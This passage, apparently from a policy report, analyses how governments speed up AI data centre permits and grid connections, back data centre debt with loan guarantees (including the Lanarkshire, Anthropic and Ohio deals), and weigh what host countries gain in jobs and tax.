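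A month saved on permits is worth tens of millions of dollars only when the project is waiting for permits, and many projects are waiting for power or electrical equipment instead. Sims cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 per cent of the AI data centres due to open in the United States in 2026 would be late or cancelled, mainly because of these shortages.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

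Britain has gone furthest in turning this idea into a programme. To become an AI Growth Zone, a site must show that it can get at least 500 MW of power by 2030 and have 100 acres ready for construction by 2028, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland's first AI growth zone*. The government prefers sites that already have planning permission or a credible way to get it by 2028. In return, the zone gets help from a dedicated government unit, priority for a grid connection and, in some regions, cheaper electricity. Some projects can also get public finance.

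According to the UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, grid connections are the biggest single obstacle. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) reports that contracted demand in the British queue rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, with data centres accounting for much of the increase. The government wants to give zones priority for capacity that other projects release, and to reserve capacity for them at particular points on the network. It hopes to bring connections forward by up to five years.

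If that works, it will be worth far more to developers than the cheaper electricity. The government estimates that the discount could save a 500 MW site up to £80 million a year, or £16 million per 100 MW. That £16 million is roughly a third of the $65 million a year that a twelve-month head start is worth in the model.

So far there is little sign of faster building. The property data firm Search Acumen counted planning permissions using freedom of information requests, and Data Centre Review published the results in *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. South Oxfordshire, which contains the first zone, at Culham, granted eight relevant permissions in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025. Culham has a large power supply left over from a closed fusion experiment, so limited grid capacity alone doesn't explain the slow start.

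North Tyneside granted ten permissions in 2025, up from four, but its zone only gained its status in September, when many of those projects were already in progress. The figures suggest that designating a zone did not produce a quick increase in projects. They are too small to show that the policy has failed, and they cover whole districts over a single year, which is a short time in planning.

The construction data firm Barbour ABI (2026) also found that approvals were slower than promised in most of the zones. The government had named five zones by January 2026 and reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* notes that this figure consists mainly of commitments and forecasts. But the South Wales zone now has its first commercial commitment, an agreement by the cloud company Nebius to install AI machines at a campus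 in Newport.

### Ready sites and acceleration zones in Europe

France prepares land before a developer arrives. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it has completed land permitting at twelve sites and identified four more near power stations, where a connection could be almost immediate. In principle, this removes the two longest waits. But a prepared site still needs a company willing to pay for a data centre. Grimm notes in *Compute für alle* that the neocloud Fluidstack has pulled out of a planned 1 GW project in France.

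The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, wants the EU to create *Special Compute Zones*, where a single office would handle all permits and decide within 180 days. Projects that met set standards would go ahead by default. The zones would favour closed coal power stations, which already have large grid connections and industrial zoning. A developer there could avoid the grid queue as well as most of the paperwork.

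The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal published on 3 June, would require each member state where companies are building data centres to name at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law taking effect. The state would assess the whole area in advance and issue a baseline permit for it. A data centre would then need further permits only for whatever the baseline didn't cover, and the authorities would have at most twelve months to decide.

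The baseline permit does not include the grid connection. Governments would have to study each zone's energy needs and ensure that network plans account for them, but the twelve-month limit would not get new power lines built. In the Netherlands, where the wait for a connection can reach ten years, a faster permit might save a developer no time.

Another weakness of the deadline is that the twelve months begin only when the developer has submitted a comprehensive application, so an authority under pressure can dispute whether the application is complete. In Wisconsin, the line company filed 564 additional documents after the review began. The regulator had no time to study them before the legal deadline, and the project might have won approval by default, so the regulator withdrew its finding that the application was complete, which sent the project back to the start.

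The act is not yet law. Two members of the European Parliament presented a draft report on it in November, but the report is not the Parliament's final position (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026). Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for adoption. On that schedule, the first zones would be due around mid-2028, and some permits would not arrive until 2029.

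National governments can act sooner. Germany is rewriting an energy-efficiency law that went further than EU rules required. According to Grimm, the draft would relax the limit on how much energy a data centre can use for anything other than its computing equipment, and exempt AI sites from having to reuse their waste heat.

### Power on the site

Letting developers generate their own electricity has shortened the wait more than any of these zones. It saves a year in the model's American estimates, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that American timelines would look more like Germany's without it.

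Gas generators are expensive, but the time they save is worth more. In the model's gas generator scenario, doubling the price of turbines adds $168 million to the cost, which is less than the estimated loss from a three-month delay. Doubling the price of gas adds only $20 million because the generators are temporary. Fuel cells arrive within three or four months and pollute less than turbines, but they cost considerably more.

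On-site gas suits sites of a few hundred megawatts better than the largest campuses, because contractors have little experience running private power systems at that scale. It also produces a lot of carbon dioxide. A gas plant that Google is building for one Texas data centre could emit more each year than the city of San Francisco, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A host with strict climate targets may have to choose between those targets and the extra year.

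### What other people give up

A shorter environmental review can miss problems. xAI opened its first Colossus site in Tennessee unusually quickly, partly by running gas turbines before it had formal air permits. The EU's zones would keep the environmental assessment but carry it out earlier and for the whole area, which avoids repeating the same work for every project. However, officials would be assessing a typical data centre, and may have less chance to question the particular one that a developer later proposes.

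If the main decision comes when the government chooses the zone, residents also have to object before they know who will build there or how large the site will be. According to Matheson, the Parliament's draft report would have governments inform communities before choosing a zone and make sure that those communities benefit directly. The benefit is usually money. English councils can keep all the business rates from a growth zone for 25 years, and Grimm describes a German plan to base local taxes on a data centre's capital or revenue instead of its small workforce. Such payments may win residents' support, but they don't restore residents' power to refuse a project.

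Giving data centres priority most clearly hurts other users in the grid queue. When a government moves a data centre to the front, a factory or housing estate behind it waits longer unless there is spare capacity. Reserving capacity for a zone can be worse, because the capacity may go unused for years before the zone has a tenant. The EU proposal would require governments to prevent speculative reservations inside the zones.

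Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend fast-tracking only projects that meet certain conditions. A developer might have to pay for new generation and grid upgrades, use clean energy, bring its own backup power, build where the grid has spare capacity, or reduce its demand when the grid is under strain. The last condition helps other users most, because they keep their supply when capacity is scarce. Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* describes voluntary agreements of this kind that the EU is trying out between data centres, energy companies and public authorities.

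A developer should accept such conditions as long as they cost less than the time saved is worth, which is about $45 million a month for a 100 MW site. But the government has to deliver the faster permit, and checking the conditions takes time too. A more direct method is to auction access to the grid, which Norwegian lawmakers are considering, according to Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026). Developers would bid for a place in the queue, and the public would receive the money.

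## How does a government backstop lower the cost of capital?

A project with permits and power still needs several billion dollars, and most developers borrow much of it. The interest they pay depends on who will repay the loan if the tenant can't. Google and Broadcom have promised to do so for Anthropic's expansion in the United States, and in August 2026 the British state made the same promise for two data centres in Scotland whose tenant is CoreWeave. A state guarantee makes borrowing cheaper by moving part of the lenders' risk to taxpayers, so its merit depends on how large that risk is and what the state charges for taking it.

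### How the loan works

A developer seldom borrows in its own name. It sets up a project company whose only business is one site or one batch of chips, and the financing then runs as follows:

1. A tenant signs a lease with the project company, often for ten to twenty years if it is renting a building.
2. Banks, insurers or investment funds lend to the project company on the strength of that lease.
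3. The project company builds the site or buys the chips, which serve as collateral.
4. The tenant's rent pays the interest and repays the loan.
5. If the tenant stops paying, the project company looks for another one, or the lenders sell the collateral.
6. A stronger company or a government pays some or all of what the lenders are still owed.

*Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026), describes the lease as the foundation of the financing. Lenders readily accept a long lease to a big cloud company. A neocloud has weaker credit, so lenders want a richer company to back it, or they must judge what the building would earn from a new tenant.

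Suppose lenders think a tenant has a 3 per cent chance of failing in any year, and that they would lose 40 per cent of the loan if it did. They need an extra 1.2 percentage points of interest to break even, and more as a reward for taking the risk. If a guarantor they trust agrees to cover the loss, the lenders can drop most of this extra interest, even though the tenant is just as likely to fail.

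Many of these guarantees protect lenders if the tenant fails, but not if the building is finished late. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites for Anthropic's expansion, Google's backstop takes effect only when the lease begins. Kohli and colleagues warn that if construction runs late, the tenant may be able to cancel the lease, and the backstop may never start.

### What Broadcom's backing did for Anthropic

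The best public evidence on price comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of how Anthropic's suppliers and lenders are financing its expansion. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A project company buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt grows with the collateral.

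They divided the debt into three tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If the full $34.5 billion were outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A investors would receive all of that plus another $15 billion from Broadcom, and the B investors would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B investors would share the last $2 billion, less than half of what they had lent.

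The 2.75-point gap between A2 and B is the closest thing to a market price for the backstop, but it overstates the backstop's value because A2 investors have the earlier claim on the racks as well as Broadcom's promise. Even without Broadcom, they would have accepted less than 8.5 per cent, because selling the racks would still repay much of their money. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as an upper bound on the backstop's value to investors. On all $24 billion of A2, that is at most $660 million a year.

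That bound covers the price of the loan but not its size. Investors put up $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, but they might not have put up $34.5 billion on those terms. If they would not have, Broadcom's backing helped Anthropic more than the gap in interest rates accounts for.

A strong guarantor doesn't always mean a low interest rate. Project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for the same expansion. Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Yet the interest rate on the $3.2 billion loan for Lake Mariner is 7.75 per cent. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support. A host government should likewise expect its guarantee to lower the rate only for the losses it covers.

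### The British guarantee in Lanarkshire

The British version is far smaller. The National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026) reports that the state-owned fund guaranteed £202 million of borrowing by DataVita, a Scottish developer. DataVita will use the loan to expand one data centre in North Lanarkshire and build another. CoreWeave has leased the full capacity of both for 15 years.

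The guarantee covers 80 per cent of a £252.5 million tranche from three banks, ING, ABN AMRO and Santander. The banks bear the risk on the other £50.5 million, so they still have a reason to check the project carefully. Two other lenders, Siemens Financial Services and the Scottish National Investment Bank, have no guarantee. The Scottish National Investment Bank, which the Scottish government owns, committed £35 million. Public bodies therefore guarantee or lend about £237 million of a loan of roughly £300 million.

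If DataVita defaulted and the lenders recovered half their money, they would lose about £150 million. Assuming they all rank equally, public bodies would bear nearly £119 million of that, the three banks about £25 million, and Siemens the rest.

The fund did not disclose a fee, interest rate or loan term in its announcement. Without knowing the fee, outsiders can't tell whether the fund is charging enough for the risk. It also did not list any reserved computing capacity or access to models in return. British users who want to use the machines in these buildings will have to rent them from CoreWeave or its customers.

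Taxpayers ultimately back the promise. HM Treasury (2026) published an agreement to ensure that the fund can meet its payment obligations. The fund has £27.8 billion of capital and can use £10 billion of it for guarantees, according to *National Wealth Fund*, a parliamentary answer by the Treasury minister Murray (2026). The Lanarkshire guarantee uses about 2 per cent of the £10 billion.

Investors soon saw the tenant as much riskier. In October, less than two months after the fund announced the guarantee, CoreWeave's bonds crashed. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reported that investors put the chance of the company defaulting at more than 60 per cent. It had $72 billion of liabilities. CoreWeave typically commits to a building for 15 years or more and rents it out for shorter periods to customers such as Meta and OpenAI, so it must keep paying if they leave. Interest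 already took up a third of its quarterly revenue in June, according to Computing's *AI-native clouds are built on borrowed time and money*.

The fund guaranteed DataVita's debt, not CoreWeave's rent, so a CoreWeave default would not automatically cost the fund money. DataVita could look for another tenant, and the fund would pay only if the new rent, or a sale, failed to cover the loan. But if CoreWeave failed, other neoclouds would probably be in trouble too, and good tenants would be harder to find.

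The fund exists to take risks of this kind. Its finance chief, Ropar, explained in *The Path to Profitability* (2025) that it can take up to five times as much risk per pound as a commercial bank, and that having no losses would suggest it was being too cautious. In 2024–25 it lost more than it had budgeted for, largely because of trouble in digital infrastructure, where it had backed many broadband companies. Lanarkshire adds to its exposure to the same broad sector.

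Many other allied governments could offer something similar, because they run export credit agencies or development banks that already guarantee loans for ships, aircraft and power stations. But when Phillips-Robins and colleagues listed prominent allied incentives in June, they didn't include loan guarantees. The incentives they listed were mainly tax breaks, faster approvals, cheaper electricity and grid investment. Their list was a selection, and they published it before the Lanarkshire deal.

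### What a one-point saving is worth

Suppose a developer borrows $3 billion to build a 100 MW data centre and buy its chips, which is close to the top of the cost range that Kohli and colleagues give. If the government guarantees 80 per cent of the loan, or $2.4 billion, and the interest rate on the whole loan falls by one percentage point, the developer saves $30 million a year while the full amount is outstanding.

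The taxpayer's expected yearly loss is the guaranteed sum, multiplied by the chance of default in a year and by the share of the money that lenders can't recover:

| Chance of default in a year | Lenders lose 40% | Lenders lose 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.6 million | $14.4 million |
| 2% | $19.2 million | $28.8 million |
| 5% | $48 million | $72 million |

If lenders would lose 40 per cent of the guaranteed sum in a default, the taxpayer's expected loss equals the developer's saving of $30 million a year when the chance of default is about 3.1 per cent a year. Above that, it would be cheaper for the government to pay the developer $30 million a year in cash. Charging a fee reduces both the public cost and the developer's saving. An annual fee of 0.5 per cent of the guaranteed sum, for instance, would raise $12 million and leave the developer with $18 million.

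An average also hides how uneven the payments are. The government pays nothing in most years, then owes $960 million in a single year. Defaults also tend to happen together, because the events that ruin one borrower, such as a recession or a fall in demand for AI, hurt the others. The National Audit Office's *Managing the government's financial investments* (2026) warns that even small percentage losses on large state investments can significantly affect the public finances.

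Governments do not always charge enough for guarantees. In March 2025 UKGI, the Treasury-owned company that advises on such liabilities, reported that the fees Britain collects on its financial guarantees do not cover the expected cost of the whole portfolio. It also counted about £18 billion of government liabilities that a major economic or financial downturn would trigger. Such a downturn would raise the expected cost by about £10 billion, and a guarantee for an AI company's landlord could fall due at the same time.

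For the developer, the saving is worth less than opening a year sooner. Over twelve years, at the 6 per cent discount rate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, saving $30 million a year has a present value of about $250 million if the whole loan stays outstanding, or about $150 million if the developer repays it in equal yearly instalments. They estimate that a year's delay to a site of this size costs roughly $550 million, so the guarantee is worth about as much as opening three to six months sooner. This slightly overstates the guarantee's value, because it ignores the tax on the saving and the effect of inflation on future interest payments.

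A weaker borrower could save much more. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street's AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, a neocloud called Volta Infrastructure had to offer a yield of more than 11 per cent on a $5 billion loan in autumn 2026, while the safest data centre bonds yielded close to 7 per cent. If a guarantee closed that four-point gap on the $3 billion loan, the developer would save $120 million a year. If the loan were repaid in equal instalments, the saving would be worth about $600 million over twelve years, which is more than the value of a year's head start. But lenders ask for those four points because they see a serious chance of losing their money. The guarantee would pass most of that risk to the public, so a government should find out why lenders consider the borrower risky before it treats a large cut in the interest rate as a success.

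### Whether the project needs public money

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against public spending on an industry this profitable, and the expected loss on a guarantee is a public cost too. But their financial model includes no borrowing, so it can't show how a guarantee would affect a neocloud.

They are more open to public loan support for makers of transformers, turbines and other scarce equipment, provided a lack of investment is what limits production. The same test is useful for data centres. A public guarantee makes sense for a sound project that private lenders won't finance on reasonable terms. If the project would go ahead without it, the guarantee only raises the owner's profit.

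The fund's chief executive, Oliver Holbourn, argued that Lanarkshire passed this test because private finance can be hard to secure for new kinds of infrastructure at this scale. In the UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, ministers presented the growth zone as a way to attract companies that might otherwise invest elsewhere. But DataVita's managing director said on the same day that work on the site was well advanced and that the first building would be finished within the year. DataVita may have started with its own money because it expected a guaranteed loan, or it may have been able to finish without one.

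Chip suppliers are often better placed than a government to give the guarantee. Google, Broadcom and Nvidia profit when a site opens and fills with their products, and they know more than a finance ministry about the resale value of used chips. They also ask for something in return. Google, for example, received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the developer of Lake Mariner. A government could likewise ask for shares or computing capacity on top of a fee.

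A public guarantee mainly relieves a supplier of risk if that supplier would have backed the project anyway. In October 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for Nscale, a young British neocloud, to develop a 460 MW data centre for Anthropic, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider's $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. The companies had not yet signed a deal. Britain's AI plans also rely on Nscale, so ministers would have reason to find out how much risk Nvidia was willing to take before offering public money.

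In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that federal loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing" for AI infrastructure. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that the suggestion alarmed investors. OpenAI had committed to more than $1 trillion of infrastructure and expected revenue in the tens of billions that year. Friar then wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that using the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

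Government guarantees make borrowing cheaper. The objection is that the public carries the risk of a private company's expansion. A foreign host government would face a stronger objection, because its taxpayers would be covering an American company's commitments.

### What the guarantor would be left with

A loan's collateral limits the guarantor's loss, but some of it loses value quickly. Data centre buildings last for decades, while Kohli and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at around seven years, and some in the industry think it could be as little as three. Friar gave the uncertain lifespan of AI data centres as one reason a government backstop might help. It is also a reason for the government to be careful, because the chips securing a ten-year loan could be worthless before the loan is repaid.

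Anthropic's five-year chip lease reduces this problem because its payments bring the debt down while the racks still have value. The Lanarkshire loan goes towards building and expanding data centres, which should hold their value for longer. But an old building may need new power and cooling equipment before it can take newer chips, and tenants may prefer a more modern one. Bloomberg reports that the investment firm KKR is avoiding data centres in remote places, where a new use may be hard to find once the lease ends. Host governments favour some sites for their spare electricity, and many of these are remote.

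To limit its exposure, a host government can guarantee the buildings but not the chips, make the loan shorter than the lease, and require the developer to put in enough of its own money to take the first losses. Like Broadcom, it can also reserve the right to take over the lease if the tenant fails. The government would then get computing capacity in return for its payment, though it would need somebody to run the machines.

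### Subsidy rules and the price of a guarantee

EU state aid rules limit when a government can guarantee a company's debt at a below-market price. In 2008 the European Commission set out when a state guarantee contains no aid. Among other conditions, the borrower must not be in financial difficulty, the guarantee should cover no more than 80 per cent of the loan, and the borrower must pay a market price for it. A guarantee on easier terms may need the Commission's approval. Britain has left that system, but its Subsidy Control Act of 2022 also includes a test of whether public support comes on better terms than the market would offer.

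If a developer pays the state the market price for a guarantee, which is what a private guarantor would have charged, most of its saving disappears. If it pays less, the difference is a subsidy, even though the state spends nothing at the start. A guarantee at the full market price is still useful where private guarantors and lenders have run out of capacity, because it may let a sound project borrow when it otherwise couldn't. So a government that wants to offer a backstop without subsidising the industry needs evidence of a shortage of finance.

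### Whether finance is short

In August, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing, and in September Kohli and colleagues named power, not capital, as the main constraint on data centres. Anthropic's yearly revenue was running at less than $9 billion in November 2025, when it announced its $50 billion expansion. Project companies and suppliers have since arranged nearly that much debt for the expansion. Much of the lending came before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so investors were willing to bet on future growth.

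By autumn many borrowers were finding it much harder to raise money. Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 people involved in data centre finance, and all of them acknowledged this. At least 18 data centre financings in the riskier parts of the debt market carried double-digit yields. One large European bank was close to its lending limit for the sector, and some insurers had reached theirs. According to The Business Times, the extra interest that investors demand on risky AI debt had risen by more than half in six months.

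These accounts describe different borrowers. Epoch AI studied one of the two leading AI developers. Google and Broadcom supported most of that developer's debt, and Epoch AI's conclusion depends partly on such companies being willing to help. The neoclouds in trouble in autumn 2026 had large debts and less certain customers. A developer with a strong sponsor could still borrow. Bloomberg noted that the technology giants had raised tens of billions of dollars in a single week, though they were paying more to borrow than a year earlier.

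But the sponsors' backing also has limits. A Citadel Securities analyst told Bloomberg that finding a strong guarantor might soon be less of a problem than finding investors willing to hold more debt that depends on the same few companies. The cost of insuring Nvidia's and Meta's debt against default reached record highs. If Google already backs a dozen projects, its guarantee on the next one reassures lenders less, because a crisis could force it to honour all its guarantees at once.

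The best economic argument for a government backstop is that a state with sound finances adds a guarantor from outside the small group of companies, such as Google and Nvidia, that lenders already rely on. The state can also tax a whole economy to meet its promises. Lenders who have as much exposure to Google or Nvidia as they want could still accept a guarantee from the British or Canadian government.

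This argument holds only if loans are scarce because lenders have reached their limits. Some investors were instead holding back because they doubted that the tenants would stay. A hedge fund told Bloomberg that it had rejected one deal because the tenant could leave if the project ran more than three months late. Oracle had recently sought to defer payments if a huge data centre in New Mexico opened late. A government that steps in for these investors may be taking on loans they were right to refuse. To find out which problem it faces, it could ask private lenders to hold a large share of the lending without government cover and see whether they accept.

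### The Ohio campus

In southern Ohio, an ally's money is helping to build an American site, the reverse of the usual direction. SB Energy, controlled by Japan's SoftBank, is developing a campus on private land and on federal property once used to enrich uranium. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives its planned size as 8 GW of computing, with 10 GW of new power generation. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease, and the first capacity should open in 2028.

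Japan is paying for much of the power. In return for lower American tariffs, it agreed to invest $33 billion in a gas-fired power project on the federal land, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. The two governments will split the income from electricity sales until Japan has recovered its money. The United States will then receive 90 per cent. The US government controls the power, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has helped decide which company gets it.

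Nvidia supplies the backstop for the data centre itself. In the summer it discussed guaranteeing the whole campus, which could have exposed it to around $250 billion, and its shares fell 5 per cent after the talks became public. Before signing in August, the companies reduced the guarantee to address investors' concerns, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reported. The final guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW, up to a maximum of $105 billion. Nvidia may extend its support to the rest of the campus but is not obliged to.

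*Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) sets out the terms Nvidia filed with the US financial regulator. If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or otherwise misses its payments, Nvidia can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, or start a sale. Nvidia then generally pays any shortfall between what the new lease or sale brings in and a guaranteed minimum value. OpenAI must repay whatever Nvidia spends, though that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt. The guarantee can last 20 years but ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

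Reports differ on how much of OpenAI's rent the guarantee protects. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, says it covers the value of the data centres, not the rent. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes support for defined portions of the lease and power payments, as well as a guaranteed residual value. The size of the guarantee fits Nvidia's broader description, because the maximum, about $25 million per MW, is roughly twice what Kohli and colleagues give as the cost of building a data centre without its chips.

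Nvidia can guarantee the lease for little direct payment because it also expects to profit from chip sales. Only its chips will go into the 4.25 GW it has guaranteed. Nvidia estimates that each generation of them could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, and it expects several generations over the life of the site. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. A foreign government that guaranteed the same lease would collect a fee and some tax but no chip revenue, so it couldn't justify taking as much risk for as little direct payment.

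A government guarantee may add little to an allied host's bid for OpenAI's next campus, because a chipmaker has already offered one and OpenAI will care more about when the power arrives. A guarantee matters more to a smaller developer without a chipmaker's backing. In Ohio, Japan and Nvidia took on different risks. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would cover much of the shortfall on the data centre, but Japan would still need a buyer for the electricity.

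## What does the host country gain and pay?

Governments usually announce the total investment in a data centre, but most of that money buys equipment from abroad. The host country gets temporary construction work, a few permanent jobs, some tax and orders for local suppliers. It gives up a great deal of electricity, some water and land, and any tax it has agreed not to collect. It may also provide a grid connection or a guarantee.

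The best figures come from Ireland, because it has hosted large data centres for over a decade. Many are from KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a study for the Irish enterprise department. The study covers benefits much more fully than costs, and KPMG states that it is not a cost-benefit analysis.

### Where the investment goes

Almost no host country makes the chips and servers that account for most of an AI data centre's cost. In an announced $1 billion project, roughly $800 million goes to foreign suppliers for this equipment. Part of the other $200 million also goes abroad, for generators, transformers and cooling plant.

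Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, put data centre investment in the country between 2021 and 2024 at RM184.7 billion ($41.7 billion) in its *Keynote Address at the Data Centre Nexus*, and acknowledged public concern about imported equipment and the lack of jobs. The Star's *Data centre boom* (2024) estimated that only about 30 per cent of such investment reaches the local economy. The share is probably lower for AI sites because their chips cost more than ordinary servers.

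A server bought abroad adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, because the national accounts add it as investment and subtract it as an import, but it does worsen the trade balance. Malaysia's current-account surplus fell from RM16.7 billion (3.4 per cent of GDP) in the first quarter of 2025 to RM0.3 billion (0.1 per cent) in the second. According to The Star's *Growth still steady, says BNM governor* (2025), the central bank governor expected the imported equipment to generate services exports later. A change in one quarter can have many causes, but data centres will keep needing imports because operators replace the chips every few years.

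Ireland's imports of AI-related goods surged from late 2025, the Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'* reported, and economists there expect exports of computer services to follow. Those exports will raise Irish incomes only by what the operators spend in Ireland on wages, supplies and tax. The profit left after tax belongs to the foreign owners.

### Jobs and suppliers

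For each megawatt of a large Irish data centre, KPMG counts 55 construction jobs and 1.8 permanent ones. A 100 MW site would employ about 5,500 people during construction and 180 afterwards. The permanent jobs pay about €70,700 on average, against €48,000 nationally. CMS's *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced* cites about 800 permanent jobs for the planned Lanarkshire zone of up to 500 MW, a similar ratio of 1.6 per megawatt.

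These ratios can help check job promises. When Trinidad and Tobago signed agreements with American technology companies in July, the announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs, according to GZERO Media (2026). At the Irish rate, 5,000 permanent jobs would need about 2.8 GW of data centres, while building 90 MW would employ that many people temporarily.

Construction jobs last only while a country keeps building data centres. In Ireland, construction supported 26,300 jobs at its peak in 2020 and 11,200 in 2024, counting those at suppliers and at the shops where workers spent their wages. KPMG expects none by 2030 if the grid operators sign no new connection contracts.

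Irish ministers have preferred a much larger number, KPMG's estimate that data centres "enable" 876,000 jobs, almost a third of Irish employment. The estimate is based on a survey of how much firms rely on nearby computing. The Irish Times (2026) called this argument absurd, because the same logic could attribute a large share of every service job in the country to data centres. About 3,300 people worked in operating data centres in 2024. KPMG also found that when a very large Irish data centre goes down, its owner can usually serve customers from elsewhere in Europe, so few of the 876,000 jobs depend on the next data centre being in Ireland.

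Tengku Zafrul, the chairman of Malaysia's investment agency, makes a better case for looking beyond jobs. Business Today's *Data Centre’s Indirect Economic Contribution Much Greater, Says MIDA Chairman* (2026) quotes him comparing a data centre to a motorway, whose value does not depend on how many toll collectors it employs. But a motorway mainly carries local traffic. The comparison suits a data centre that local firms use and could not replace with one abroad, and it suits one serving American users much less well.

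Local suppliers may be the most durable gain. Irish construction firms learned to build data centres at home and now build them across Europe. KPMG estimates these exports at €2.1 billion in 2024, about 40 per cent of foreign sales by Ireland's specialist builders. Operators have also supported training, such as Microsoft's courses with a Dublin school and university. A country starting now can't count on developing similar suppliers, because the Irish firms will be competing for its contracts.

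### Tax, and tax given away

Ireland collects about €60,000 a year in local business rates for each megawatt. The jobs supported by operating a large site bring in about €87,000 more in income tax and social insurance, though only around two-fifths of that comes from people who work at the data centre. KPMG did not estimate corporation tax, which could be the largest item or close to nothing, depending on where the owner books its profit.

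India's tax holiday makes this division of profit explicit. Under the February 2026 budget, a foreign company that uses approved Indian data centres to sell cloud services worldwide pays no Indian tax on that income until 2047. It must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax. PwC's *India budget 2026 impact on foreign investors and multinationals* adds that if a related company runs the data centre, the tax authority will accept a profit of 15 per cent on that company's costs.

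Suppose that Indian company spends $2 million a year per megawatt on running and depreciating the building, which is close to the Irish cost. Its taxable profit would be $300,000, and India would collect $75,000 at a company tax rate of about 25 per cent. If the company also owned the chips, its costs and tax would be several times higher. But while the chips are new, the foreign company could sell nearly $2 million of computing a month from that megawatt, and India would tax none of its profit on sales abroad.

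Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a saving for an eligible site that comes to about $600,000 per megawatt a year when spread over twelve years at their discount rate. India loses this money only if the project would have come anyway and India could have taxed it. The second condition was in doubt because it was unclear when using an Indian data centre gave a foreign company a taxable presence. EY's *Budget 2026 tax proposals and opportunities in India data centers* (2026) describes the tax holiday as a way to settle that uncertainty, but also describes India's costs as attractive without it. Google had pledged about $15 billion and Microsoft $17.5 billion before the budget, according to Rediff's *India Data Center Tax Holiday & GCC Safe Harbor Boost*.

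Malaysia subsidises data centre investment through tax breaks. Some companies can either deduct an allowance of 60 or 100 per cent of their capital spending or choose a special tax rate of 10 or 15 per cent, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by AMRO, an organisation that monitors East Asian economies. If imported chips qualify for the allowance, the largest tax relief goes to the spending that benefits Malaysia least.

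Finland, by contrast, raised its electricity tax on data centres in July 2026, from 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour to the general rate of 2.24 cents. The Finnish Parliament's *Betänkande FiUB 28/2025 rd* (2025) estimated the extra revenue at €47 million a year. A data centre that uses as much electricity per megawatt of capacity as Ireland's do would pay about €110,000 more per megawatt each year.

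The tax increase risked deterring investment. Google paused its expansion in Finland over the draft law (Kavanagh, 2025, *Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax*). The government planned a new support scheme costing about €30 million a year, then dropped it in September. The finance minister, Riikka Purra, argued that Finland's appeal did not depend on tax subsidies (Xinhua, 2026, *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers*). Dozens of data centres were under construction at the time and around 100 more were planned. Many of those plans probably predate the tax rise, so the next few years will be a better test of her claim.

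### Whether hosting protects the tax base

Leicht offers a more ambitious reason to want AI companies' business. Most governments rely heavily on taxing wages. If AI systems replace many workers, that revenue falls just as more people need help, while the income moves to the companies that sell the AI. The United States can tax those companies' profits, but other countries may be unable to unless some of the business falls within their tax jurisdiction.

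Hosting a data centre may not let a country tax much of an AI company's profit. The company can argue that its profit comes from the model, the brand and the customer contracts, which it can hold in another country, and that the data centre only provides a service at cost plus a margin. India has agreed to tax data centres on that basis when they serve a related company. Ireland collects a great deal of corporation tax from American technology companies, but they also have headquarters and intellectual property there. Large operators told KPMG that having headquarters and data centres in the same country was advantageous but not strictly essential.

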